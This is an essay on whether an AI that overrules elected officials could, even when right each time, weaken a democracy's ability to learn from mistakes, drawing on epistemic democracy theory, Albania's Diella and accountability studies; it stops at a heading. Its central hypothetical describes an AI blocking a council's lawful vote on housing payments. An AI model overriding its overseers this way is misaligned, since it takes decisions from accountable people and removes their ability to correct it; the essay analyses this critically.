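# Democracy as an error-correcting system and the long-run cost of letting AI overrule officials

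## What it means for an AI to overrule an official

One long-standing defence of democracy accepts that democracies make many bad decisions. It holds that elected government is strong largely because the people who live with a bad decision can find out that it was bad, complain about it, and vote for someone who will change it. The idea draws on work by the philosophers John Dewey, Elizabeth Anderson and Hélène Landemore, which the next section discusses. It also raises the question of whether a society that relied on an AI system to overrule elected officials, or the people they appoint, could still find and correct its own mistakes, even if the AI had the better answer every time.

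In a hypothetical case, a city has always paid housing benefit directly to landlords, and its council votes to pay tenants instead from April. Councillors think that people should handle their own rent and that landlords will treat them better if they do. The AI system that runs the payments predicts that some tenants will fall behind and that the change will cause about 40 extra evictions in its first year. It blocks the change, so the money still goes to landlords in April.

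The system could have just sent the councillors its forecast. That would have been advice, because the AI would have stated its judgment and the councillors would still have decided. The council might even bind itself to discuss every forecast in open session and answer it in writing, and the forecast would still be advice as long as the council's vote decided who got the money in April.

Refusal, where the AI declines to carry out an instruction, is harder to classify. Suppose the system will not run payments under the new rules, but the finance office still employs clerks who can. The clerks take over, the tenants get their money, and the refusal costs the city some overtime. If the city had instead let its last benefits clerk go years ago, and no other contractor could take over in under nine months, the refusal would work exactly like a veto for those nine months. A refusal becomes an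 override when officials have no other practical way to act, so whether the same software's refusal is an override can depend on how many clerks a city has kept.

An AI system overrides an official whenever its judgment takes effect in place of the official's decision. The simplest way is to block the decision. The system might also let the new rule run for a month and then switch the payments back, or substitute its own rule, such as one that pays tenants directly only if they have never been in arrears.

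A rough way to separate these cases is to ask whether the tenants would get the money if the council heard the forecast, disagreed with it, and voted for the change again. If they would, the AI was advising. The test is less clear when officials could disagree but never do. A benefits manager who approves four hundred recommendations a day, with one keystroke each, has full authority over them on paper, but it is doubtful whether she is deciding anything. To settle a case like hers, one would have to know what would actually happen if she rejected a recommendation, not just what the statute says.

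### Two senses of "right"

An override is "right case by case" if the AI's choice has the better expected result in that decision alone, given the evidence available at the time. The forecast of 40 evictions is an average over the many ways the year might go, and in some of them the council's rule would have done no harm. So an AI can be right case by case and still occasionally block a rule that would have worked.

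"Better" is also judged here by the council's own standard. The councillors do not want evictions either, and if they believed the forecast, they would think the change was not worth making. If the AI and the council wanted different things, they would be disagreeing about whose aims should count. That question underlies an old and serious objection to government by experts, but the objection does not depend on learning, and it would hold even if overrides did no harm in the long run.

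There is a more demanding sense of "right", on which a choice is right only if it comes out best after one counts all of its later effects, including what it does to the council's next ten decisions about housing. The two senses can come apart. Suppose that the override spares 40 households this year. Suppose also that, because the rule never ran, the council knows less about how its tenants manage money, and that this ignorance leads to housing decisions that cost three extra evictions in each of the following twenty years. That makes 60. The override was right case by case, and it left the city 20 evictions worse off. (All of these figures are made up; they show only that the sum can come out this way.)

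Let *g* be what an override gains in the decision itself and *h* the harm it does to later decisions. An override is right case by case when *g* > 0, and right in the demanding sense when *g* − *h* > 0. Over a run of overrides, the total is the sum of the *g*'s minus the sum of the *h*'s, which can be negative even if every *g* is positive.

This is why the puzzle exists only for the first sense. If every override were right after counting everything, the city could not be worse off overall because of them, since the count would already include any harm to later decisions. It would have to cover the effects of a standing habit of overruling, such as what officials come to expect, as well as the effects of each override. The council's own decisions might still get worse, but the gains would outweigh that harm. The section "Would a far-sighted AI avoid these costs?" discusses whether a wiser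 AI would do this fuller count itself.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, with the part of the discussion that examines each step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Public decisions improve over time partly because people learn which ones failed and change them. "How democracies are supposed to find and correct mistakes" gives the theory behind this premise, and "How well elected governments learn, and what happened when experts replaced them" gives the record.
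2. Such learning needs feedback, meaning information about what a decision did that reaches people able to change it. An override cuts feedback off, because a blocked rule has no results for anyone to look at. The evidence is in "What nobody learns when a decision is blocked".
3. It also needs accountability: officials must answer for results to people who can remove or sanction them. Councillors who expect the system to catch a bad rule have less reason to write a good one, and voters cannot judge them on a rule that never ran. "What officials do when they expect to be overruled" takes this up.
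4. And it needs practice. People learn to weigh public questions by having to settle them, and they may stop bothering once their answers make no difference. This is the matter of "What citizens lose when their decisions stop counting".
5. The losses from many overrides add up, and they spread to decisions in which the AI had no part. What a council learns from housing benefit also bears on its debt advice, its homelessness service and its next budget. "Models in which better answers leave a society knowing less" works through the conditions under which this happens.
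6. So a run of overrides, each of them right case by case, can leave the later decisions of officials and voters worse than they would have been without the overrides. "Ways to intervene that keep feedback alive" asks how much of this damage a different design could avoid.

The conclusion is only that overrides can do harm on balance. They do so if the loss is larger than what they gained, and none of the steps establishes the size of the loss. Feedback, accountability and practice are separate routes to the same result, so the argument could still hold in a weaker form without one of them. But it depends on the first premise, because if councils hardly ever learn from their failures, an override that hides a failure from them takes away very little.

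The argument also depends on people continuing to make decisions that matter. If an AI permanently took over every public decision and was always right, a council's declining understanding of housing policy might not leave anyone without a home. One could still object to such a government, but not on the ground that it made later decisions worse. The argument is strongest when an AI overrules officials on some questions and leaves them to manage the rest with whatever knowledge they still have.

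The argument also faces a moral objection. In the example, the council would ordinarily learn from its rule by seeing the evictions it causes, and the best available forecast is that 40 households would lose their homes. Anyone who thinks the override is a mistake has to explain why what the city would learn justifies those evictions, and why those 40 households should bear the harm.

### How close this is to practice

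Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI now helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. In both roles they describe, AI helps with a decision that someone else makes. In September 2025, the government of Albania appeared to go much further by giving an AI system binding authority.

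The prime minister, Edi Rama, said then that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, ridding them of corruption. His government gave no details about human oversight, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. According to the cabinet website's entry on Diella, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, the system had recorded 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and put its digital seal on 36,000 documents. The entry gives its title as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Sealing a certificate doesn't overrule anyone, but awarding all the contracts would have, because the software's choice of winner would have replaced an official's.

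The legal texts are much more modest than the announcement. Two presidential decrees of September 2025, which appointed the prime minister and his cabinet, made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" but gave Diella itself no powers. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament nevertheless asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions, arguing that the President had created a new ministerial structure without a constitutional basis. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the majority found that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. It also found that using a technological tool cannot create,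 extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official or body that legally holds the power must answer for whatever an office does through an AI system.

Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports some conditions the Court attached to any public use of AI. Institutions must guarantee human oversight, and it must be possible to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

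It is uncertain how much weight these statements will carry, because the Court never examined the merits. It rejected the case on form and standing, since the decrees addressed one named office-holder and laid down no general rule, and the members of parliament could not show an injury to their own powers. The decrees remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). Two judges dissented because they wanted the merits heard. They thought that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting software as a minister is more than a matter of image. But neither they nor the majority thought that Diella could exercise a minister's powers.

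Under the majority's reasoning, the block in the housing-benefit example would legally count as an act of whichever public body held the power over payments. That body would have to defend the block even if nobody in the building could have lifted it by April.

The procurement system was still at an early stage in late 2026. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that in March Rama gave 2027 as the target for procurement with AI. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports that he later said experts had drafted 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had cleared them, and construction was about to start. In the same remarks he said that ministers no longer have anything to do with tenders. So officials in Albania have lost a power of decision, but Rama credited the change to the Centralised Purchasing Operator, a state agency with a human administrator.

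By November the plans had become narrower. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a system in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents. Work on it is only now beginning. Rama has called procurement run wholly by AI a dream of his, and a complicated one, according to 24 Ore's *Rama*. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". If the finished system works that way, outsiders will at least be able to see what it did, an ability they tend to lose when AI overrules an official.

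Diella has a minister's title but no legal power to overrule an official. Payment or tax software in other countries may work differently under other laws. Albania therefore has no record yet of officials and voters living under an AI that overrules them. Most of the evidence for the steps above has to come from settings where some other reviewer makes the final decision: courts that strike down laws, state-appointed city managers, video review in sport, and decision aids in medicine.

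## How democracies are supposed to find and correct mistakes

"Epistemic" defences of democracy rest at least partly on its ability to reach good decisions, but they disagree about where those decisions come from. Anderson (2006), in *The epistemology of democracy*, compared three accounts: the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem on majority voting, a 2004 theorem about diverse groups, and John Dewey's view of policies as trials, which philosophers call experimentalism. She asked how well each explained three features that she thinks any democracy has. Its citizens know different things, they discuss questions as well as voting on them, and they can respond to a decision once it is in force, for example through the next election or a protest. She found that Dewey's account best explained all three.

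Which account is correct matters in practice to a council whose housing rule an AI has blocked. The two theorems concern the chance that a group picks the best answer on one occasion, and the AI in the housing-benefit example has already done better than the council at that.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member votes for the option she believes is correct, and each has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right. The votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

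The arithmetic is easy to check for three voters who are each right 55% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.17. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than any of them alone. For any odd number of voters *n*, the same sum runs over every possible majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

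Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With 101 voters the sum is about 84%, and with 1,001 voters it is more than 99.9%.

These figures depend heavily on both the accuracy and the independence of the voters. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a bigger electorate does even worse. If all 101 vote as the same newspaper advises, they in effect cast one vote, so a newspaper that is right 55% of the time gives a majority that is right 55% of the time, however many readers it has.

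Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, but real voters share newspapers, parties and friends, and they talk to each other. Discussion might make each voter more likely to be right, but the theorem does not represent how, and too much discussion undermines independence. The theorem also does not require citizens to know different things. A hundred and one people with the same job and schooling would do just as well, as long as their errors were independent. Finally, the model does not include anything that happens after the votes are counted.

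### The claim that diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied group of problem-solvers can outdo a group of the ablest ones, or, in their phrase, that "diversity trumps ability". They offered a theorem and a computer simulation. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a mathematician's critique that appeared in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in October 2014, sets out the theorem's conditions, with one repair of her own. In slightly simplified notation they are:

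- There is a finite set of options. Each option *x* has a value *V*(*x*), no two options have the same value, and the best option is *m*.
- A problem-solver is a rule *φ* that takes an option and returns one at least as good, so *V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*). A second go adds nothing: *φ*(*φ*(*x*)) = *φ*(*x*).
- Every solver fails to reach *m* from at least one starting point.
- At every option except *m*, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
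- One solver has a better average result than any other.

The members of a group take turns improving the current option until none of them can improve it further. Solvers are drawn at random from a pool, and the same one can be drawn any number of times. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* at least as large as *N*₁, such that *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the *N*₁ individually best solvers out of *N* drawn.

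*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of the mechanism, adapted here to the council. Four drafts of a housing rule, A to D, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Ruth can improve A to B and C to D. Omar can only improve B to C, and Jean can only improve A to B. Averaged over all four starting points, Ruth's results are worth 0.75 and the others' about 0.69 each, so Ruth is the most able. But if she starts from A, she gets stuck at B, and so would a committee of fifty Ruths. If Omar joins her, he can improve B to C, and she can then improve C to D.

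Thompson mainly objects that the conditions already contain the conclusion. They guarantee that the whole pool working together always finds the best option and that the ablest solver alone sometimes does not. They also guarantee that any number of copies of the ablest solver will do exactly as well as one. It follows immediately that the whole pool beats the copies.

She uses a die to show what the random draws contribute. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly turn up every face, so a random group of fifty will almost certainly include all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will turn up number 1 far more than fifty times, so the best fifty of them are all copies of number 1. The comparison is really between all six solvers and number 1 alone. Nobody selecting a workforce or a legislature faces that choice, because people do not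 come in identical copies. Ten human painters would divide up the work on a house, while ten copies of one algorithm might all paint the same wall.

Thompson also found an error in the original statement. Hong and Page had not required the options to have different values, and without that condition solvers can go back and forth between two equally good options and never reach the best one.

In the simulation, ten randomly chosen search procedures beat the ten best of 6,840 at finding the highest of 2,000 points. Thompson reproduced this result but doubted that diversity explained it. When she assembled groups of ten that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, every one of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the random group's success to randomness, which computer scientists have long known to help search algorithms.

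*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem against Thompson. It rejects her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and attributes her objections to a failure to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. But it accepts that her discussion of randomness has considerable value for epistemic democrats. Page replied that her counterexample violates a condition stated in his 2007 book, that some solvers can always find an option of higher value. According to Romaniega, the book words the condition differently and omits several others that the proof needs.

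A model can be useful even when its proof is easy, and the example of Ruth and Omar illustrates something that happens on real committees. But the theorem assumes that somebody like Omar is always available, so it is poor evidence about how often this happens.

### Landemore's argument for including everyone

Hélène Landemore has nevertheless built a general defence of democracy on Hong and Page's results. In *Democratic Reason*, a conference paper with the same title as her 2013 book, Landemore (2009) argues that on most political questions the many are likely to be wiser than any small group of them chosen in advance. This is a bolder claim than that of earlier epistemic democrats, who had argued only that democracy does better than tossing a coin.

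She divides democratic decision-making into deliberation, in which people identify problems and propose solutions, and majority voting, in which they predict which proposal will work best. Both draw on what she calls cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people picture problems, search for solutions and understand cause and effect. She illustrates deliberation with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which the jurors build a case that none of them could have put together alone. Nearly all of them start out ready to convict, but one who grew up in a slum knows that nobody stabs with a switchblade the way the prosecution supposes. The jurors also work out from marks on a witness's nose that she normally wears glasses and could not have seen the killing clearly.

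She then argues that the easiest way to make a group cognitively diverse is to let more people into it, and she thinks this is worth doing even if the newcomers lower the group's average ability. She calls this result "Numbers Trump Ability".

Her claim about voting relies on another of Page's results, which concerns predictions. If several people forecast a number and one takes the average of their forecasts, then

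error of the average = average individual error − spread of the forecasts,

where errors and spread are squared distances. Landemore takes this to mean that diversity matters as much as ability when people's judgments are simply added up. Romaniega objects that one cannot increase the spread and expect the individual errors to stay where they were. He is right, and small numbers are enough to show it. Suppose a new rule would really cause 40 evictions. Two councillors who forecast 30 and 50 have an average individual error of 100 and a spread of 100, so their joint forecast is exactly right. If the second councillor says 70 instead, the spread rises to 400. But the average individual error rises to 500, and the joint forecast is now wrong by 10 evictions.

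Romaniega also finds a contradiction in Landemore's use of the theorem about diversity and ability. Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently large random group always agrees unanimously on the best option, but Landemore has written elsewhere that deliberation rarely ends in unanimity. If so, real deliberation fails to meet at least one of the conditions, and the theorem does not apply to it. Romaniega then proves a rival theorem, on assumptions that allow for disagreement and deadlock, in which an abler and less diverse group outperforms a more diverse and less able one. He does not think this result has social content either. It shows how much conclusions in this framework depend on the starting assumptions, and his assumptions would favour "epistocracy", or giving more power to those who know more.

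Landemore allowed in a 2021 exchange with the philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, that rule by the knowledgeable might work for a while, perhaps even better than democracy. But one of her objections is that nobody can foresee what problems a society will face, so an epistocracy would sooner or later need the views of someone it had excluded. Romaniega replies that an uncertain future is just as good a reason to choose people competent enough to deal with surprises.

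Landemore's point about time concerns new questions and does not explain how anyone finds out that an old answer was wrong. She acknowledges this gap in *Democratic Reason*, where she counts experience and time-tested knowledge as part of a people's collective wisdom but sets them aside. The only passage of time in her model is the delay that representatives introduce between citizens' contributions and the resulting policies. An assembly that included every relevant voice could still adopt a bad housing rule, and she does not describe what would happen next.

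The gap matters more given Landemore's views on elections. In the conference paper, she already argued that choosing representatives by lot would preserve more cognitive diversity than electing them, though she thought then that societies might have to accept elections as a second best. She recommends selection by lot much more firmly in her later work, including the book *Open Democracy*. According to a 2021 review of the book on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing officials by lottery, she answers critics who say that amateurs cannot run a complicated country by arguing that experts can advise them and that their diversity makes them competent as a group. The reviewer notes that the book gives expert advice a single paragraph.

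When assembly members are chosen by lot for one term, voters cannot remove them for a rule that went badly, because the members never have to ask voters for another term. Voters can still protest, or hope that the next assembly repeals the rule. On Anderson's account this is a real loss, because she counts elections among the ways a democracy learns. If elections are only a way of selecting people to deliberate, lot may well be the better method.

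### Dewey's account of policies as trials

The American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote on democracy from the 1880s to the 1940s, thought that inquiry begins when something in people's lives stops working for them. Suppose the city's tenants find that landlords who get their rent directly from the council ignore requests for repairs. For Dewey, the first task is to define the problem, and people can get this wrong. The problem might be the way the city pays rent or a shortage of housing inspectors.

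The council then tries a new rule, which in Dewey's terms is a hypothesis that landlords will treat tenants better if tenants hold the money. The city starts testing it in April. Some results appear in figures the council already collects, such as arrears and evictions. The council learns of others only if somebody complains, such as a tenant whose landlord has started demanding rent in cash. The council uses this evidence to revise the rule, or voters elect a council that will, and the revised rule becomes another test.

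Dewey treated aims the same way. The council might learn that tenants valued handling their own rent much more than expected, or that most found it a worry and wanted the old system back. Either finding would change the city's view of what a good housing policy is for, as well as how to get one.

Anderson prefers this account because it explains why a democracy needs to keep listening after it has decided. In Condorcet's model, a voter in the minority ought to conclude that she was probably mistaken, so she has little reason to keep arguing. In Hong and Page's model, the group stops when nobody can improve on the current option, so no dissenters remain. But if policies are trials, somebody has to report how they are going, and people who opposed a policy are often quick to notice its faults. A free press spreads their reports, protests let officials hear from people they had not thought to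 ask, and regular elections let voters act on what they have heard.

Her main example, drawn from fieldwork by the economist Bina Agarwal, is the community forestry groups that manage village woodland in South Asia. Women gathered most of the firewood but made up less than 10% of the groups' members. When some groups banned firewood collection to protect the trees, trips that had taken women one to two hours took four to five. The men who made the rules did not go on these trips. Adding more men to the vote would not have helped, since they all lacked the same information. Women's dissent led to reform.

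The case is good evidence that people burdened by a rule can know things that its makers do not, and that these things may come out only once the rule is in force. But the groups may not have needed a trial to learn them. If women had been half the members, they might have predicted the longer trips and talked the men out of a total ban. To that extent, the case supports fuller discussion beforehand, which Landemore also wants, as much as correction afterwards. Correcting the ban afterwards also meant that women spent extra hours looking for wood while it lasted.

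Anderson's argument is about what elections and protests are for, not how well they work. Voters may reward and punish governments for the wrong things, as "How well elected governments learn, and what happened when experts replaced them" discusses.

### Whether Dewey was trying to track the truth

Epistemic democrats usually assume that a political question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, and that democracy is good at "tracking" it. Dewey may not be one of them, since some leading scholars of his work doubt that he had an epistemic argument at all. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?*, reports that Robert Westbrook finds no logical argument for democracy in Dewey's writings, and that Cheryl Misak thinks Dewey struggles to explain democracy's value to a sceptic.

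Festenstein himself thinks there is such an argument, scattered across many texts. As he reconstructs it, people inquire to solve problems, and they succeed best by experiment, with every assumption open to challenge. Social experiments need free access to evidence, and they need criticism from anyone whose experience might count against the policy being tested. Democracy provides the best conditions for both, so anyone who wants to solve social problems has a reason to support it.

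A sceptic will question whether the case for experiment is also a case for democracy, since a company can run trials on its customers without giving them a vote. Dewey partly answers this in his reply to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought that responsible administrators understood public affairs better than the befuddled public did. Dewey argued that experts who become a separate class are "shut off from knowledge of the needs which they are supposed to serve", and so fail by their own standards. As Festenstein points out, this argument applies only to administrators who are trying to meet public needs.

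The AI in the housing example is built to serve the council's aims, so Dewey's argument applies to it. But it might not be cut off from knowledge of people's needs the way Lippmann's administrators would be, because it could read every complaint the city receives and send every tenant a questionnaire. Dewey's argument would then depend on whether people can say what they need before they have lived under a policy, and whether they keep complaining once officials no longer decide.

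Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, accepts that Dewey saw democracy as a kind of inquiry but denies that Dewey thought its aim was to discover a fixed truth. On Fuerstein's reading, a policy is correct if people across society would still endorse it, on informed reflection, after living with it. They can be wrong about this beforehand, so there is something to find out. But the answer consists partly of their own attitudes, which the policy may change.

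Fuerstein's example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Americans opposed it by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported it by 61% to 31% in 2019, though the arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s. Fuerstein thinks people changed their minds because they experienced living in a society where gay people gradually gained rights. He offers this only as a suggestive story, and the percentages do not distinguish the effect of the laws from that of television or of one generation replacing another.

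If he is even partly right, "the council's own standard" is less settled than it looks. An AI that judged same-sex marriage in 2004 by what Americans then wanted would have reached a different answer from one that judged it by what they would want after fifteen years of experience. Blocking the policy would also have prevented some of the experience that changed the standard. Fuerstein's definition allows that a very good forecaster might have predicted the shift, because what people would come to endorse is a matter of fact. But he doubts that any group of experts could make such predictions alone. He says economists who propose a universal basic income can calculate the wages that displaced workers have lost but easily miss the sense of purpose that went with the job. He was writing about human experts, and whether the same limit would hold for an AI is an open question.

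### How each defence fares against a more accurate AI

The conditions of Condorcet's theorem do not hold in practice. If they held exactly, no AI could be much more accurate than a large electorate, because a million independent voters who are each right 55% of the time are almost certain to be right together. But the case at issue assumes that the AI has the better answer. Someone who values majority rule only because it is right 84% of the time should prefer a system that is right 90% of the time, just as she would prefer 1,001 voters to 101. Fuerstein reports that Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote a major recent defence of democracy based on the jury theorem, accept that accuracy alone is unlikely to justify giving everyone a vote.

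Landemore argues against rule by experts on the grounds that the group as a whole knows more than any part of it. This argument does not work against an AI whose answer is better than the group's. She could say that the AI should join the discussion as one more participant with an unusual way of thinking. In Hong and Page's model that could only help, because no solver ever makes an option worse. This is a good argument for letting an AI advise a council, but it does not explain what is wrong with overriding councillors who have heard the forecast, discussed it at length and voted for the worse option anyway.

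The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are wiser than the public as a whole, but argues that a claim to superior knowledge does not justify ruling over others who could reasonably reject that claim. His objection holds however accurate the AI becomes. But like the dispute over whose aims should count, it does not depend on learning.

An argument that overrides make later decisions worse therefore needs something like Dewey's account, in which the council's vote is one stage in a longer process that also includes the arrears, the tenants' complaints and the next election. An AI that improves the vote may cut off the rest of that process. A defender of the AI could reasonably answer that its forecast of 40 evictions also came from experience. Other cities may have paid tenants directly and recorded what happened, and if their records are good enough, this council may have little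 left to learn by trying it too.

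## How well elected governments learn, and what happened when experts replaced them

An override can prevent only the learning that would have happened without it, so the argument depends on how well elected governments learn from their mistakes.

Nobody has directly measured how well elected governments learn. Economists and political scientists have measured parts of the process, mostly in India, Brazil and the United States, with mixed results.

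### What newspapers and audits do

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) studied how 16 Indian state governments responded to failed harvests and floods between 1958 and 1992, through public grain distribution and relief spending respectively. It compared each state with itself over time, after removing changes common to all of India in a given year. A 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution in a state with median newspaper circulation, and a 2.28% rise in a state at the 75th percentile. States also responded more strongly where more people voted and where elections were closer.

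To explain this, Besley and Burgess use a model with three kinds of politician. Some always help people in need, some never do, and opportunists help if it will win them votes. A voter who learns that the incumbent made an effort can rule out the kind who never helps, so she votes for him. Newspapers make her more likely to learn of his effort, which gives opportunists a reason to work harder.

Newspaper circulation in regional languages predicted a stronger government response, but circulation in Hindi and English did not. This is the best evidence that the result isn't just due to newspapers selling best in states that are becoming richer and better educated, which might look after people better anyway. If a general rise in education explained the result, circulation in all three groups should have predicted a stronger response. Regional papers are also the ones most likely to report what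 a state government did about a local drought.

This is good evidence that information and elections together make governments act. It is weaker evidence that governments learn, because a drought is not a policy mistake and India had had written codes for spotting and relieving famines since the 1880s. The codes did not stop major famines under British rule. After independence, officials mostly knew what to do, and a voting public that read the papers gave them a reason to do it.

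Audits of Brazil's local governments show in more detail how elections affect the people in office. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to check how it had spent its federal money. In Itapetinga, they found that 12 of the 16 tenders they examined for school lunches had attracted only one bid. The town hall had posted each notice an hour before the deadline, and the only firm that replied in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

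Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audits of 496 municipalities to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not. The share of money lost to corruption was 27% lower under first-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 for an average municipality. Second-term mayors might be a different sort of politician, so the study also compared places where the incumbent had barely won the previous election with places where he had barely lost. It then compared second-term mayors with only those first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. The gap remained in both comparisons. Ferraz and Finan could not completely rule out that mayors steal more in their second term because they have had time to learn how.

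The prospect of re-election had no comparable effect on mismanagement that voters would hardly notice, such as badly stored medicines or school lunches past their expiry date. Mayors who wanted another term took more care over what people could see. (How their behaviour changes when they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes is a separate matter, for "What officials do when they expect to be overruled".)

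To punish corruption at the polls, voters also need to know which mayors are corrupt. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, an earlier study of the same programme, compared municipalities that auditors happened to visit before the 2004 elections with those visited afterwards. When the report came out before the election, each additional violation in it cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*. Corrupt mayors won about as often as clean ones when the report came out afterwards.

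Telling voters more about how their politicians had performed had no detectable overall effect on how they voted in Metaketa I, a set of coordinated randomised trials. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman, Humphreys and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. Researchers planned seven trials in six countries and completed all but the one in India. In each, they gave some voters the information shortly before an election. The teams had agreed in advance to pool their results, so that nobody could publish only the successes.

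In one of the trials, in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, Boas, Hidalgo and Melo gave voters flyers saying whether auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. The flyers made no difference to how people voted, although people told the researchers they would vote against a hypothetical mayor whose accounts had been rejected.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the audit study, but differences in how the information spread may explain the conflict. Local radio broadcast the audit results to whole towns, and the mayor's opponents could use them for weeks. A flyer reaches one household and gives nobody else a reason to bring the subject up. If that explanation is right, a democracy learns from facts about a failed policy only when journalists, rival politicians or angry residents draw attention to them.

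### Disasters and sharks

Even well-informed voters may reward the wrong things. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined votes in nearly every US county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and federal spending there on natural disasters in the three years before each election. This spending was either relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, or preparedness, such as flood defences.

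Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a head increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, while preparedness spending produced no measurable gain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. The second figure assumes that flood defences and similar projects lose 6% of their value each year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere. Both figures are averages, so additional projects might prevent less damage per dollar. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, roughly as one would expect if politicians had noticed which spending wins votes.

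Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief when it came as direct payments to individuals, but not when it paid for things like clearing debris. Voters may therefore have liked getting cheques more than they disliked planning ahead. It is also very hard to see how bad a flood would have been without the flood defences.

Other researchers think voters are less short-sighted than this. Bechtel and Mannino found that people oppose spending on preparedness because they lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages, rather than because they have never lived through a disaster (summarised in WashU's *Preparation versus relief*, 2021). The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes a 2022 study which concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both studies concern what voters want,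 while Healy and Malhotra measured what voters rewarded at the polls, and people might want flood defences but forget who built them.

A more famous attack on voters' judgment is *Blind Retrospection*, in which Achen and Bartels argued that New Jersey voters punished President Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks, as voters elsewhere punish governments for droughts and floods. Sharks killed four people off the state's coast in July 1916, and Wilson did badly in its beach towns that November. Achen and Bartels compared the change in Wilson's vote since 1912 in beach counties with the change in other counties, and found that the attacks had reduced his vote by more than 3 percentage points, according to Salon (2022). They estimated a loss of about ten points in the beach communities themselves, in a passage quoted by the history site Bunk. If voters blame a president for shark attacks, an election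 result is weak evidence of whether his policies worked.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, compared every fatal shark attack in US history with county results from every presidential election from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. They also reworked the New Jersey figures, because neighbouring beach counties tend to swing together for many reasons and so are not independent evidence. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* reports that this adjustment raised the probability of seeing so large a drop by chance from about 1% to about 32%. The result for individual towns shrank when Fowler and Hall corrected errors involving town boundaries that had moved.

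Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that the larger test missed the point. They said they had argued that voters lash out when they are suffering and can somehow connect the suffering to the government, not that shark attacks generally sway presidential elections. In 1916, they said, the attacks had ruined the summer trade of towns that depended on it. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), a paper on sharks, tourism and the 1916 vote, has since reopened the debate.

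One election in one state is too little evidence to settle this. Healy and Malhotra's data allow a broader check because they cover both the damage from each disaster and the spending that followed. Damage by itself had no statistically significant effect on the vote for the president's party. The estimate was slightly negative, so some voters may well blame presidents for the weather, but the government's response mattered more. The better reason to worry about voters is that they overlook prevention.

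For the housing rule, this suggests that the council would learn more from harm it caused than from harm it prevented. Forty evictions in a year are painful and easy to connect to a decision the council took in the spring, so voters would probably hear about them and object. If the council had instead kept a rule that prevented evictions, few people would thank it, and a later council might scrap the rule without realising what it did.

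### What officials do with evidence

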